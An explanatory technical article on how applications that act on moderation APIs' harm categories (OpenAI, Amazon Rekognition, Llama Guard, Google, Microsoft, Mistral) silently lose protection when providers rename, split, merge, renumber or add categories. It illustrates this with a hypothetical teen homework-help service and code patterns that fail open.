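# Keeping applications safe when moderation providers change their harm categories

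## How an application comes to depend on a provider's harm categories

Content moderation is deciding which text and images a service shows, holds back or reports. Many companies that run a chat assistant, a comment section or a learning app send each item to a moderation API, a hosted service that returns harm categories, scores or both. They then write their own rules for acting on the results. The model that assigns the categories is a safety classifier, and some companies run one on their own machines instead. A harm taxonomy is the provider's list of harm categories, with their definitions and any hierarchy. The integrator is the developer or organisation whose application acts on categories that another party defined.

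This dependence is widespread in large part because moderation services are cheap and convenient. Perspective API, a classifier of toxic comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and ran inside the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread to free access, a single score that was easy to use and Google's reputation, and then to habit, as people used it because others had. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced the endpoint's present model, lists Grammarly and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among the users.

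A hypothetical homework-help service for teenagers relies on OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Students type questions and upload photographs of worksheets, and a language model answers. The service blocks sexual content and shows a crisis message with helpline numbers when a student writes about self-harm. It sends violent content to a human reviewer, since an essay on the Somme and a threat against a classmate may both score high for violence.

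### What the API returns

OpenAI returns four fields for each item. The `flagged` field is a single true or false value for the whole item. The `categories` field holds a true or false value for each of thirteen categories, and `category_scores` holds a number between 0 and 1 for each, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. The `category_applied_input_types` field lists whether each score applies to the text, the image or both.

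OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows the complete response for one frame of a war film. The overall flag is true. The `violence` category scores 0.86 and is flagged, while `violence/graphic` scores 0.38 and is not. The guide does not give the cut-offs for either category. According to *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the equivalent page from the French AI company Mistral, the company picks the cut-off that performs best on its internal test set, and customers may substitute their own.

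In the fourth field, the war-film frame has empty lists for harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors, because OpenAI's model checks those categories only in text. Their flags are still false, but an empty list means the classifier did not check the category, so the false flag does not mean it checked and found nothing. If a student uploads a photograph of a cruel handwritten note about a classmate, `harassment` comes back false whatever the note says. For sexual images of minors, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate image classifier, and it tells developers not to send suspected child abuse material to this model at all.

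The homework service's three rules draw on seven of the thirteen categories.

| Action | OpenAI categories behind it | Checked in images? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | `sexual`, `sexual/minors` | `sexual` only |
| Crisis message | `self-harm`, `self-harm/intent`, `self-harm/instructions` | All three |
| Human review | `violence`, `violence/graphic` | Both |

The other six (harassment, hate and illicit advice, each with a more serious subcategory) trigger nothing.

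### From a definition to a stored record

Suppose a student using a homework service asks for help with an essay and adds, in the same message, that they have started to hurt themselves. Whether the service shows a crisis message depends on a chain of eight links. OpenAI controls the first four: the category's definition, the training labels, the model and the response format. OpenAI also publishes the fifth, the client library, but the service chooses when to upgrade it. The service controls the last three: the policy layer (its own code and settings that turn categories and scores into actions), the action and the record of that action.

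An application depends first on how the provider defines each category. `self-harm/intent` covers a speaker who is engaging in self-harm or intends to, and OpenAI counts eating disorders as self-harm. The provider chooses these boundaries. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a paper on an earlier version of the system, OpenAI's Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that much of their data came from a US context and that they fitted the taxonomy to it. They also note that their scheme counts "I will kill you" as violence even though a reader of fiction might not object to it. OpenAI's documents sometimes define the same category differently. The guide defines `illicit/violent` as illicit advice that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. *Moderations*, OpenAI's technical reference for the same endpoint, extends the category to advice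 on procuring any weapon, without mentioning whether the purchase is illicit.

People then turn the definition into training labels. At OpenAI, outside annotators worked from written instructions. Staff held regular calibration sessions on cases where annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. This is good practice, but it means a category's working boundary can shift while its published definition stays the same. For Perspective, Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone, so even an integrator who had read the definition carefully would have misunderstood the labels.

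The model learns from those labels, and partly from customers' traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so they used the latest classifier to pick out likely cases for annotators to label for the next round of training. The resulting accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for text, which is higher when a classifier finds more harmful items and flags fewer harmless ones. A perfect score is 1. The model scores 0.950 for `sexual`, 0.875 for `violence`, 0.841 for `self-harm` and 0.673 for `self-harm/instructions`. The homework service's crisis rule therefore relies on less accurate detection than its blocking rule, even before the provider changes anything.

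An integrator can request this model as `omni-moderation-latest`, an alias that moves to new versions, or as `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, a pin that stays on one version.

The student's message can get lost in the response format or the client library. OpenAI sends the category as `self-harm/intent`, but the official Python library calls it `self_harm_intent` because Python does not allow hyphens or slashes in attribute names. The library has one fixed field per category, which software generates from OpenAI's specification. OpenAI's *feat(api): add omni-moderation model* (2024), the code change that accompanied the 2024 model, added fields for the two illicit categories. However, the library's fields do not always match the categories a model returns. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a developer pointed out that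 the Python library already showed a null for "illicit" when the older model did not return that category at all.

Agno's documentation describes a worse mismatch. Agno is a framework for building AI agents, and its *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail* lets the integrator choose which categories should stop a request. `sexual` and `violence` work, but names with hyphens or slashes, such as `self-harm/intent`, can fail to match the library's field names when OpenAI flags the content. The program then raises an ordinary exception, Agno logs it, and the request goes on to the language model. If the homework service had used this option, its student might have received essay advice and no helpline number. Engineers say that such a system fails open, meaning that it lets content through when the moderation result is missing or cannot be interpreted. A system that fails closed stops the content instead.

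The policy layer is the first layer that the integrator controls. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". The homework service follows this advice by offering help when a message is flagged for self-harm and sending messages flagged for violence to a reviewer.

The last link is the record, which often stores the provider's categories directly. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* describes a gateway between applications and language models that writes the names of violated categories to its log and usage record. Those names may mean something else in two years. Regulators also have their own categories. Online platforms in the EU must file statements of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* requires one of sixteen categories for each statement. These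 include self-harm and violence, but there is no category for sexual content. "Adult sexual material" is only an optional keyword, so a platform that blocks it has to choose a main category such as protection of minors or a breach of its own terms. Such choices are recorded in a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another.

### Three ways to act on the result

The simplest integration refuses a message whenever the overall flag is true. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* describes this as the basic option in NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit for putting checks around language models, along with more detailed options. This integration takes minutes to set up, and it covers any category the provider adds later, because OpenAI sets the flag to true whenever any category is flagged. The integrator assumes that the provider's idea of what deserves a flag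 will stay close to its own. Even if it does, this approach is too blunt for the homework service, because a student in distress would get the same refusal as one who had typed something obscene.

Acting on named categories solves that problem, and the homework service works this way. Its rules assume that the names, definitions and subcategories will stay the same. Choosing the names needs care even before the provider changes anything. NVIDIA's sample code for detailed checks looks at harassment, hate, sexual content and violence, so an integrator who copied it would have no rule for self-harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* page for its separate Guardrails tool describes a check that also takes a list of categories, but covers all of them if the integrator supplies no list. A test that uses only the four harms in NVIDIA's sample would not show the difference between checking those four and checking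 every category.

NVIDIA's sample also substitutes False when a category is absent from the response, as code commonly does. False is then a default, the value or behaviour that applies when a category, setting or score is absent. If a provider renamed `violence`, the old rule would keep running but never fire again. This would be a silent drop, a harm signal that someone sent or intended but that disappears on the way to a decision, with no error.

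In the third style, the integrator sets a threshold for each category and acts when the score, the number returned for that category, is above it. NVIDIA's example uses thresholds of 0.7 for harassment, 0.6 for hate and 0.8 for violence, so it would act on the war-film frame, which scored 0.86. The homework service can use a fairly low threshold for showing its crisis message, where a false alarm does little harm, and a higher one for sending a case to a reviewer.

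They also add the assumption that 0.8 will keep meaning what it meant when somebody chose it. OpenAI and Mistral both warn that they keep improving the underlying model and that rules built on scores may need recalibration. To find out whether a score's meaning has changed, an integrator needs a reference set, a fixed collection of labelled items to rerun through the classifier. Many users of Perspective had much less to check against. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who used only one of its six scores, set a threshold such as 0.7 and often did not report the threshold. Jigsaw had scaled the scores against an artificial half-toxic, half-harmless dataset, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity in a real comment section.

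Setting a threshold can also narrow protection unintentionally. By default, API7's gateway relies on OpenAI's overall flag. Once the integrator lists thresholds for any categories, the gateway ignores all the others, even when OpenAI flags them. The documentation's example lists `violence` and `harassment/threatening`, so the student's message about self-harm would pass under those settings. Mistral has an explicit setting for whether unlisted categories still count.

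In practice, integrators mix these styles. One of NVIDIA's examples refuses anything with an overall flag, then applies its own cut-off for violence. Finer control seems worth having for a service like this one, but each step towards it makes the integrator's code depend on more of the provider's current behaviour. If the provider changes that behaviour and the integrator doesn't update the code, this causes version drift, a growing mismatch between what the provider runs and what the integrator's code, thresholds and records are based on.

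### Why providers change their categories

Providers sometimes change their categories in response to new harms. Mistral's latest moderation model came with updated categories that include "Dangerous", "Criminal" and one for jailbreaking, which means trying to get a language model to break its safety rules. A jailbreaking category would have made little sense in a filter for newspaper comments.

Better models make other changes possible. OpenAI built its 2024 classifier on GPT-4o, which handles images as well as text. This let it extend six existing categories to images and add the two illicit categories for text. A homework service that already accepted photographs would have gained protection without writing a new rule, if it also began sending them to the classifier.

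Definitions also improve with use. Markov and colleagues argue that subcategories reduce disagreement between annotators and separate cases that differ greatly in severity. Their taxonomy had one category for self-harm. OpenAI now has three, which lets an integrator distinguish a message from a student who needs help from one that gives instructions for self-harm.

In *New priority offences* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, combined encouraging suicide and encouraging serious self-harm into one kind of illegal harm, and added cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted sexual images, as another. Regulated services must now revise their risk assessments to match. These changes don't require moderation providers to alter their APIs, but they give customers a reason to ask. OpenAI's self-harm category already includes suicide, but its `sexual` category does not depend on whether the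 recipient wanted the image, so it cannot single out cyberflashing.

Sometimes a provider closes a service to work on something else. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues quote the explanation given by Jigsaw, its owner: "we are setting our sights on new challenges". Any application that still calls Perspective will need another classifier, with another taxonomy, by the new year.

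## The kinds of change, and what they did at major providers

When Perspective closes, all its categories will disappear at once. In most changes, though, the provider keeps the service running and rearranges only some of its categories. Some of an integrator's rules then keep working, while others stop working or start acting on the wrong content.

A change to a provider's harm categories can be described as a relation between the set of old categories, A, and the set of new ones, B. Each set also includes "none", for content that fits no category. The relation contains the pair (a, b) if some content that used to belong to a now belongs to b. If each member of A is paired with exactly one member of B, and no two members of A are paired with the same member of B, both taxonomies divide content in the same way, even if the category names differ.

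The integrator's code compares identifiers rather than handling this relation directly. An identifier may be a name such as `violence`, a code such as S10, or a category's place in a hierarchy. A rule keeps its effect only while its identifier applies to the same content, and that can fail in eight ways.

| Change | Relation between old and new | What a rule written for the old set does |
|---|---|---|
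| Addition | Content that had no category gets one | Rules on named categories ignore it; a rule on the overall flag acts on it |
| Removal | A category has no successor | Never fires again |
| Renaming | One to one, under a new name | Never fires, although the classifier still detects the harm |
| Split | One category becomes several | Never fires, or fires on only part of the content if one piece keeps the old name |
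| Merger | Several categories become one | Never fires, or fires too widely if the merged category keeps an old name |
| Move under another parent | Same category, different place in the hierarchy | A rule on the old parent loses the content, and a rule on the new parent gains it |
| Renumbering | Same category, different code | Fires on a different harm if the provider reuses the code |
| Redefinition | Same name, different boundary | Fires on more content than before, or less |

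A program that checked each response against a list of known names would detect most additions, renamings and splits. It would miss redefined categories and reused codes, because every identifier in the response would already be on the list. An addition may also be partly a split, if the new category takes some of its content from an existing one, and a single update often contains several types of change.

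### Amazon Rekognition, version 6.1 to version 7

Amazon Rekognition is an image and video analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its moderation feature returns labels, arranged in levels from broad to specific, with confidence scores. The feature originally had four top-level categories (Explicit Nudity, Suggestive, Violence and Visually Disturbing) and 18 subcategories. In October 2020, AWS added six more top-level categories: Drugs, Tobacco, Alcohol, Gambling, Rude Gestures and Hate Symbols. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories* (2020), the update also improved detection in the existing categories.

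This change only added categories, and its effect depended on how the integrator had written the filter. A filter that checked only for the four old names would have kept letting swastikas through, while one that held back any labeled image would have started holding back photographs of beer.

The next change was much larger. AWS (2024) announced 26 new labels, a third level in the hierarchy and a way to identify animated and illustrated images. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* maps version 6.1 labels to version 7 labels. The top-level labels map as follows:

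| Version 6.1 | Version 7 | Does a filter on the old name still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Nudity | Explicit | No |
| Suggestive | Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing; Swimwear or Underwear | No |
| Drugs | Drugs & Tobacco | No |
| Tobacco | Drugs & Tobacco | No |
| Violence | Violence | Yes, and it gains explosions |
| Visually Disturbing | Visually Disturbing | Yes, but it loses explosions |
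| Rude Gestures | Rude Gestures | Yes |
| Alcohol | Alcohol | Yes |
| Gambling | Gambling | Yes |
| Hate Symbols | Hate Symbols | Yes |

A filter on the ten old top-level names therefore stops matching four of them, including the one for explicit nudity, which is probably the main reason many customers bought the service. The other six still match, so the filter continues to block and log some content, which can hide the problem. Counting the categories would not reveal it, since both versions have ten at the top level.

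Version 7 of the taxonomy still contains "Explicit Nudity", as a second-level label under "Explicit", beside "Explicit Sexual Activity" and "Sex Toys". If the integrator's code looks for the name at any level of the response, it will still stop a nude photograph, so a quick test with one would pass. But the code will miss an image of sexual activity, which the old category included, unless the classifier also gives that image the nudity label.

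The split of "Suggestive" is a more welcome change. In version 6.1, a swimwear shop that filtered on top-level names had to accept or refuse bikinis and implied nudity together. Version 7 puts swimwear and underwear in their own top-level category, but the shop can filter them separately only after it rewrites its rule. Until then, the old rule filters out neither bikinis nor implied nudity.

The merger of "Drugs" and "Tobacco" removes a distinction that some integrators need. According to the mapping, drug products and tobacco products both become "Products" under "Drugs & Tobacco". Drug use, drug paraphernalia and smoking share another second-level label. Pills and smoking keep their own names at the third level. In version 6.1, a platform that allows cigarette packets and bans drugs could tell them apart by category, but it can't do so with the new labels in the mapping. Changing the platform's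 rule to use "Drugs & Tobacco" would block drugs again, but it would also block cigarette packets.

Explosions moved from "Visually Disturbing" to "Violence", where they are now a third-level label under "Graphic Violence". Suppose a news site blurs disturbing images and sends violent ones to an editor. A photograph of an explosion used to be blurred at once, and now it waits for the editor. Both rules still work, and both category names are unchanged. AWS's table for top-level filters doesn't show the move, because it maps "Visually Disturbing" to itself. The move appears only in the more detailed table for second-level labels, which an integrator who filters at the top level has no obvious reason to consult.

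Version 7 removed the harm label "Illustrated Explicit Nudity", which existed in version 6.1. It now gives a drawing the same nudity or sexual-activity label as a photograph and reports "Illustrated" or "Animated" separately, as a content type. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Improving Content Moderation with Amazon Rekognition Bulk Analysis and Custom Moderation* (2024), which reproduces an AWS article, includes a sample result for a drawing of an explosion. The labels "Violence", "Graphic Violence" and "Explosions and Blasts" each score 92.6%, and a separate table gives the content type "Illustrated" a score of 93.9%. An art site that wants to allow drawn nudes and block photographed ones now has to check both the label and the content type, because the labels alone no longer distinguish the two.

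Integrators with more specific rules had more to repair. Version 6.1 had 35 second-level labels. Fifteen of those names appear unchanged somewhere in AWS's version 7 mapping. Three more differ only in one capital letter, so an exact comparison fails. For example, "Female Swimwear Or Underwear" became "Female Swimwear or Underwear". The remaining 17 are gone. If a rule requires both levels to match, as in "Violence / Weapons", only six of the 35 pairs survive, because many labels that kept their names moved down to the third level. A filter on exact pairs therefore lost 83% of its rules, compared with 40% for a filter on broad categories.

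A label hierarchy can limit the harm when a specific label changes. Rekognition replaced "Self Injury", which was under "Violence", with "Self-Harm", two levels down in the same category. If the homework service had used Rekognition for photographs, its crisis rule would have stopped firing, but its rule on "Violence" would still have sent the picture to a human reviewer, though the student would have waited longer for help. A broad rule behind each specific one seems a sensible precaution, but it works only while the label stays under the same parent.

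AWS updated its image moderation before its video moderation, so for some months the two used different taxonomies. A developer using AWS's Ruby library reported this in the GitHub issue *Rekognition GetContentModeration response differs from documentation*. Another participant suggested that the "Drugs & Tobacco" label in the documentation was available only to customers who had opted in to a private version. An application that moderated both images and video needed rules for both sets of names, and a developer who followed the new documentation could have broken a working video filter.

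### OpenAI's additions from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has mostly added categories and kept the old names, which disrupts existing code less. It launched the present endpoint in August 2022, and *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described a service that detected sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. Markov and colleagues had trained the underlying classifier on eight categories, including a fifth main category, harassment. They held harassment back for further improvement, so developers got seven.

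| Stage | Categories | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 7 | `sexual`, `sexual/minors`, `hate`, `hate/threatening`, `violence`, `violence/graphic`, `self-harm` |
| By `text-moderation-007`, the last text-only model | 11 | `harassment`, `harassment/threatening`, `self-harm/intent`, `self-harm/instructions` |
| September 2024 | 13 | `illicit`, `illicit/violent` |
| November 2026 | 13, and a separate image classifier | Signals for potential child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material |

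OpenAI kept every category name, so a program written for the seven categories of 2022 would still find all seven today. It would miss harassment and illicit advice unless it also acted on the overall flag. In that case, it would have started refusing questions about how to shoplift (OpenAI's example of illicit content) in September 2024, even if nobody at the company running the program had decided that it should.

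#### Hate and harassment

It is unclear whether `hate` became narrower when OpenAI added `harassment`. The 2022 definition, in a copy of the notes to OpenAI's evaluation dataset on Ecosyste.ms, limits the category to hate based on one of eight characteristics, including race, religion, disability status and caste. OpenAI's current definition begins with the same sentence, then adds that hateful content aimed at groups outside that list, such as chess players, counts as harassment.

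The related category `hate/threatening` changed similarly. An early version of the guide, preserved in dao-ai's *适度*, defines it as hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm "towards the targeted group". The current definition repeats the list of protected characteristics after those words.

The narrowing is slight in wording, since the first sentence of the old definition already restricted `hate` to the listed characteristics, and the second is mainly about where everything else should go. The practical effect could be larger. Before developers had a harassment category, abuse of chess players was either flagged as `hate` or not flagged under any abuse category. Developers who relied on `hate` to catch some of this abuse were using it for content that the new definition expressly excludes. The definitions alone cannot show how often the classifier flagged such content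 as `hate`, or whether it stopped. A developer who wants to keep the broader protection should have rules for both categories.

The definition of harassment changed between the paper and the product. In 2022, Markov and colleagues described harassment as content that might torment or annoy individuals in real life, or make harassment more likely. The product's category covers harassing language towards "any target", which includes groups.

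Threats are a more serious problem for the homework service. In the 2022 scheme, they belonged to violence. OpenAI now defines `violence` as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and `harassment/threatening` as harassment that includes violence or serious harm towards someone. A message threatening a classmate fits the second definition better, and the homework service has no rule for that category. In practice the categories overlap. In the sample response in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, one item scores 0.99 for `violence` and 0.63 for `harassment/threatening`. The service's violence rule would have caught that item, but a service that wants threats to reach a reviewer should add a rule for `harassment/threatening` rather than rely on the overlap.

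#### Violence in essays

The wording of `violence` has also become broader in one respect. In their 2022 paper, Markov and colleagues separated threats and support for violence, which they wanted to flag, from "neutral depictions of contextualized violence", which they did not. Today's published definition has no such exception. Read literally, it covers a school essay on the Somme, because the essay depicts death and injury. OpenAI's annotators may still work from instructions that exempt such essays. An integrator who expected history essays to pass, based on the 2022 paper, would have reason to check the size of the reviewers' queue.

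#### Subcategories that do not nest

When OpenAI added `self-harm/intent` and `self-harm/instructions`, it kept `self-harm`. This is less disruptive than Amazon's split of "Suggestive", because a rule on `self-harm` still has a category to match. However, that rule does not necessarily cover the two new categories.

The slash in a name like `self-harm/intent` is best read as a description, because the parent category may not be flagged whenever the child is. OpenAI defines `self-harm` as content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm. A student who writes that they plan to hurt themselves tonight is expressing an intention, which belongs under `self-harm/intent`, but they are arguably not doing any of those three things. The scores can also differ from what a strict hierarchy would produce, where the narrower category could never score higher. In the forum's sample response,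 `illicit/violent` scores 0.242, slightly above the 0.231 for its apparent parent `illicit`, even though OpenAI defines the first as a more serious form of the second.

#### A new category outside the list

OpenAI added its separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in November 2026, outside the existing list of categories. Its *Release notes* (2026) describe one signal for potential CSAM and another for potential AI-generated CSAM, which help organisations decide which images to review first. In OpenAI's technical reference, the result is a separate object with its own categories, scores and overall flag.

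Acting on the overall flag does not cover this addition, because the ordinary moderation result is unchanged. The homework service would have to gain approval, send photographs to another model and write a rule for that model's response. The old category `sexual/minors` still applies only to text, though its name might easily lead a developer to think that the ordinary endpoint detects abuse images. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns that the general moderation model does not replace dedicated detection, and recommends tools that compare uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images.

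### Codes that change their meaning

Llama Guard is Meta's family of safety classifiers, which integrators run on their own machines. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of output is "safe" or "unsafe", and for unsafe content a second line lists category codes such as "S1,S2". The output doesn't include the category names, so the integrator's software has to supply what each code means.

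Llama Guard 2 had eleven categories, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists fourteen for the next version. Meta put two of the three new ones, elections and code interpreter abuse, at the end of the list, so adding them didn't move any existing category. It put the third, defamation, in fifth place, which moved every category after it down by one.

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
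| S1 | Violent crimes | Violent crimes |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent crimes |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Sex-related crimes |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Child sexual exploitation |
| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialized advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
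| S10 | Suicide and self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Suicide and self-harm |
| S12 | (none) | Sexual content |
| S13 | (none) | Elections |
| S14 | (none) | Code interpreter abuse |

Seven codes, S5 to S11, changed meaning in Llama Guard 3. Suppose the homework service had used Llama Guard 2, showing a crisis message for S10 and blocking messages marked S11, and then installed version 3 without changing its rules. A student who wrote something racist would trigger S10 and receive a crisis message with helpline numbers. A student who asked for ways to hurt themselves would trigger S11, the old code for sexual content, and the service would block the message as obscene. Sexual content would trigger S12, for which the service has no rule, and would reach the language model.

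In the first two cases, the program receives no unfamiliar codes. It runs normally and still shows the crisis message from time to time, so somebody who checked only how often the message appeared might notice nothing odd. A test with a violent crime would also pass, because S1 to S4 did not move. The third case introduces a new code, S12, so a service that raised an alarm for unknown codes would detect the change at the first sexual message it received. Even this depends on luck, because if Meta had also removed a category, there might have been no new codes.

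Old records have the same problem. If the service stored "S10" without the model version, nobody can later tell whether a student's message was flagged for suicide or for hate. Staff who charted S10 entries by month would be counting both harms together.

Llama Guard 4 kept version 3's category numbering. Meta describes it as a "drop-in replacement" for the two larger version 3 models, which is accurate as far as the codes go. In the model card's sample code, in a copy on Hugging Face, the question "how do I make a bomb?" returns S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons. An application still using version 2's codes would read that result as hate.

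Meta's own documents, however, differ in how they define the codes. The model card for version 4 lists threats and intimidation as examples of non-violent crimes, S2. Meta's prompt guide has a longer description of S2 for integrators to include in their instructions to the model, with examples such as fraud, burglary and hacking, but it does not mention threats. For S12, the card lists only "erotica", while the guide also includes depictions of nude adults. An integrator using the right model and code could therefore still change a category's boundary by choosing the longer description. The homework service would have to consider S2 as well as S1 if it wanted a reviewer to see threats between classmates, although the name "non-violent crimes" does not make this obvious.

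The same caution applies to the crisis message. Llama Guard's self-harm category covers content that enables, encourages or endorses self-harm, and has no equivalent of OpenAI's `self-harm/intent`. A student who says they have been cutting themselves may therefore not trigger the category, whatever its number.

Google's interfaces have a milder version of the numbering problem. Developers can reach its Gemini models through the Gemini API or Google Cloud, and both use category names such as `HARM_CATEGORY_HATE_SPEECH`. The Python code for the Gemini API (Google, 2025) assigns numbers 1 to 6 to categories for PaLM, Google's earlier family of language models, and starts the Gemini categories at 7. Google Cloud's *Class HarmCategory (2.4.0)* has no PaLM categories and numbers the shared names in a different order.

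| Category | Number in the Gemini API | Number in Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8 | 1 |
| Dangerous content | 10 | 2 |
| Harassment | 7 | 3 |
| Sexually explicit | 9 | 4 |

Code that uses the category names will work with either interface. Problems arise when an integrator stores the numbers, for example in a database column, and later switches interfaces. Number 3 is harassment in Google Cloud but PaLM's violence category in the Gemini API. When Google moved from PaLM to Gemini within the Gemini API, it avoided this problem by giving the new categories new numbers and leaving the old ones in place, as data formats often require. Meta could have done the same by making defamation S12.

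Both interfaces also still include the name of a deprecated Google category, civic integrity. Google Cloud's reference notes that the election filter behind it is no longer supported. A rule for that category still compiles because the name is still in the library, so an integrator would have to read the description to learn that no filter can trigger the rule.

### Microsoft and Mistral

Microsoft replaced a whole taxonomy when it moved customers from Content Moderator to Azure AI Content Safety. For text, Content Moderator returned three numbered classes: sexually explicit language, sexually suggestive language and offensive language. For images, it used "adult" and "racy". Azure AI Content Safety has the same four categories for text and images: hate, sexual, violence and self-harm.

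This one replacement includes most of the types of change in the first table. The two sexual classes merge into one category, and a severity level now partly separates explicit from suggestive material. Violence and self-harm are new categories. The third class, offensive language, has no full successor, since hate covers insults based on religion but no category covers ordinary swearing. A children's game that used the third class to catch swearing would need another tool.

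The scale changed too. Content Moderator scored each text class between 0 and 1, while Azure AI Content Safety reports text severity as 0, 2, 4 or 6 by default. If a developer updated the category names but kept the old rule "act above 0.8", the application would act on any text with a non-zero severity. This mistake is less dangerous than a rule that never fires, because users would complain about it fairly quickly.

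Mistral's main change was to split its category for dangerous and criminal content in two. The combined category was one of nine in its first moderation model, from November 2024, and the latest model separates them. An integrator who blocked the combined category now needs two rules to keep the same protection, but could instead treat a question about a risky stunt differently from one about fraud.

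Providers put a new harm such as jailbreaking in different places. Mistral and Google Cloud added it to their existing list of categories. Microsoft put it in Prompt Shields, a separate check that the integrator has to call in addition to the one for harmful content. An application that calls only Azure's four-category check has no protection against jailbreaks, even if it sends everything to that check and acts on any result above zero.

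## How an unknown category disappears or crashes the program

When a provider adds a category to its ordinary response, the new name must pass through the client library, the policy layer and the records, which developers usually designed before the category existed. Suppose OpenAI added a category called `sextortion` for threats to publish someone's intimate images. A student pastes such a threat into the homework service and asks what to do. OpenAI's response sets `flagged` and `sextortion` to true and all thirteen existing categories to false.

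### In the client library

Many client libraries convert the response into an object with one fixed field per category, so a new category may have no field to go into. The source code in Docs.rs' *async-openai 0.18.3*, a client for the Rust programming language, defines eleven category fields and no field for anything else. Serde, the component that does the conversion, ignores unknown fields unless the developer forbids them, so `sextortion` would disappear while `flagged` would still arrive as true.

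The same client requires all eleven fields, so the conversion fails with an error if OpenAI removes or renames one. An integrator who saw the client reject an incomplete response in testing might reasonably but wrongly expect it to reject one with an unfamiliar category too.

Client libraries had to handle unknown categories when OpenAI added two illicit categories in September 2024. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* describes the update as backwards compatible. Existing programs did keep running, but that doesn't mean they gained the new protection. In a reply, a developer reported an `illicit` score of 0.945 when the request named the new model and null when it named no model, even though OpenAI's reference already listed the new model as the default.

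This version of the Rust client lets the integrator specify only the older text models or omit the model. If OpenAI's default had moved to the new model, as the reference said, a client that omitted the model would receive flags for the illicit category and discard them.

OpenAI's Python library had declared both illicit categories as required booleans, which did not allow the null that the developer saw. A user reported the mismatch, and OpenAI later made both fields optional. Python treats a null as false in a condition, so a rule that checked `illicit` would have run without an error and never triggered.

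The developer on the forum also found that the Python library returned older subcategories under two spellings, such as `harassment/threatening` and `harassment_threatening`, but returned the new one only as `illicit_violent`. Code that looked up `illicit/violent` would have found nothing.

An integrator who relied on release notes could easily have missed all this. OpenAI's *CHANGELOG.md* for the Python library records the change under version 1.49.0 as "add omni-moderation model", without naming the new categories. Bug reports are probably a poor guide to how often categories disappear, since developers tend to file them when something visibly breaks.

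### In the policy layer

If the client library passes everything on, the integrator's own code can still lose the new category. One common design is a loop over a fixed list of names:

```
checked = ["sexual", "sexual/minors",
           "self-harm", "self-harm/intent", "self-harm/instructions",
           "violence", "violence/graphic"]

for name in checked:
    if response.categories[name] is true:
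        apply(rule_for(name))
```

This loop reads seven values and stops. `sextortion` is in the response, but the program never looks at it.

Another design goes through the categories in the response and looks up an action for each:

```
rules = {"sexual": BLOCK, "self-harm": CRISIS_MESSAGE,
         "violence": REVIEW, ...}

for name, value in response.categories:
    if value is true:
        action = rules.get(name, ALLOW)
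        apply(action)
```

This program does reach `sextortion`, finds no entry for it and uses the fallback, `ALLOW`. The developer may have chosen that fallback so that harassment and illicit advice would trigger nothing, but it also applies to harms that nobody at the service has considered. Listing those six categories with `ALLOW` beside each would be safer, because the program would then use the fallback only for unknown names. If the developer had written `rules[name]` without a fallback, Python and many other languages would raise an error instead.

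Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, can run Llama Guard and return the result in a format like OpenAI's, so it has to look up codes such as S11 in a table. At one stage of development, a code missing from the table raised an error. In Meta's *update as per comments*, the program instead logs a warning and returns a result marked as safe. A comment in the code gives the reason: "we don't know what the invalid codes can map to".

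The program checks all the codes for a message together, so a single unknown code makes it report the whole message as safe. If a future version of Llama Guard returned "S11,S15" for a message that encouraged suicide and also fitted a new category, the result passed to the application would not include either harm, even though S11 is in the table.

The safe result is also inconsistent, because every category flag is false but every category score is 1.0, the highest possible. An application that acts on flags would let the message through, while one that acts on scores would block it. Acting on scores would also block ordinary questions, because the toolkit gives the same scores to all safe messages, including a test question about the benefits of the Mediterranean diet.

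A program can decide whether to stop a message without looking up the harm category. If it acts on the word "unsafe" in Llama Guard's output, it will stop the message even if it can't interpret the category code. It needs the lookup table only to choose a response, such as a refusal or a crisis message.

### A true flag with no category behind it

In the sextortion example, the homework service receives a response that looks contradictory from its side:

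| Part of the response | Value | The service's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `flagged` | True | None |
| `sextortion` | True, if the client library keeps it | None |
| Seven categories with rules | False | Block, crisis message or human review |
| Six other known categories | False | None |

The overall flag is true, but every category the service checks is false. No rule fires, so the student's message goes to the language model just as a question about homework would.

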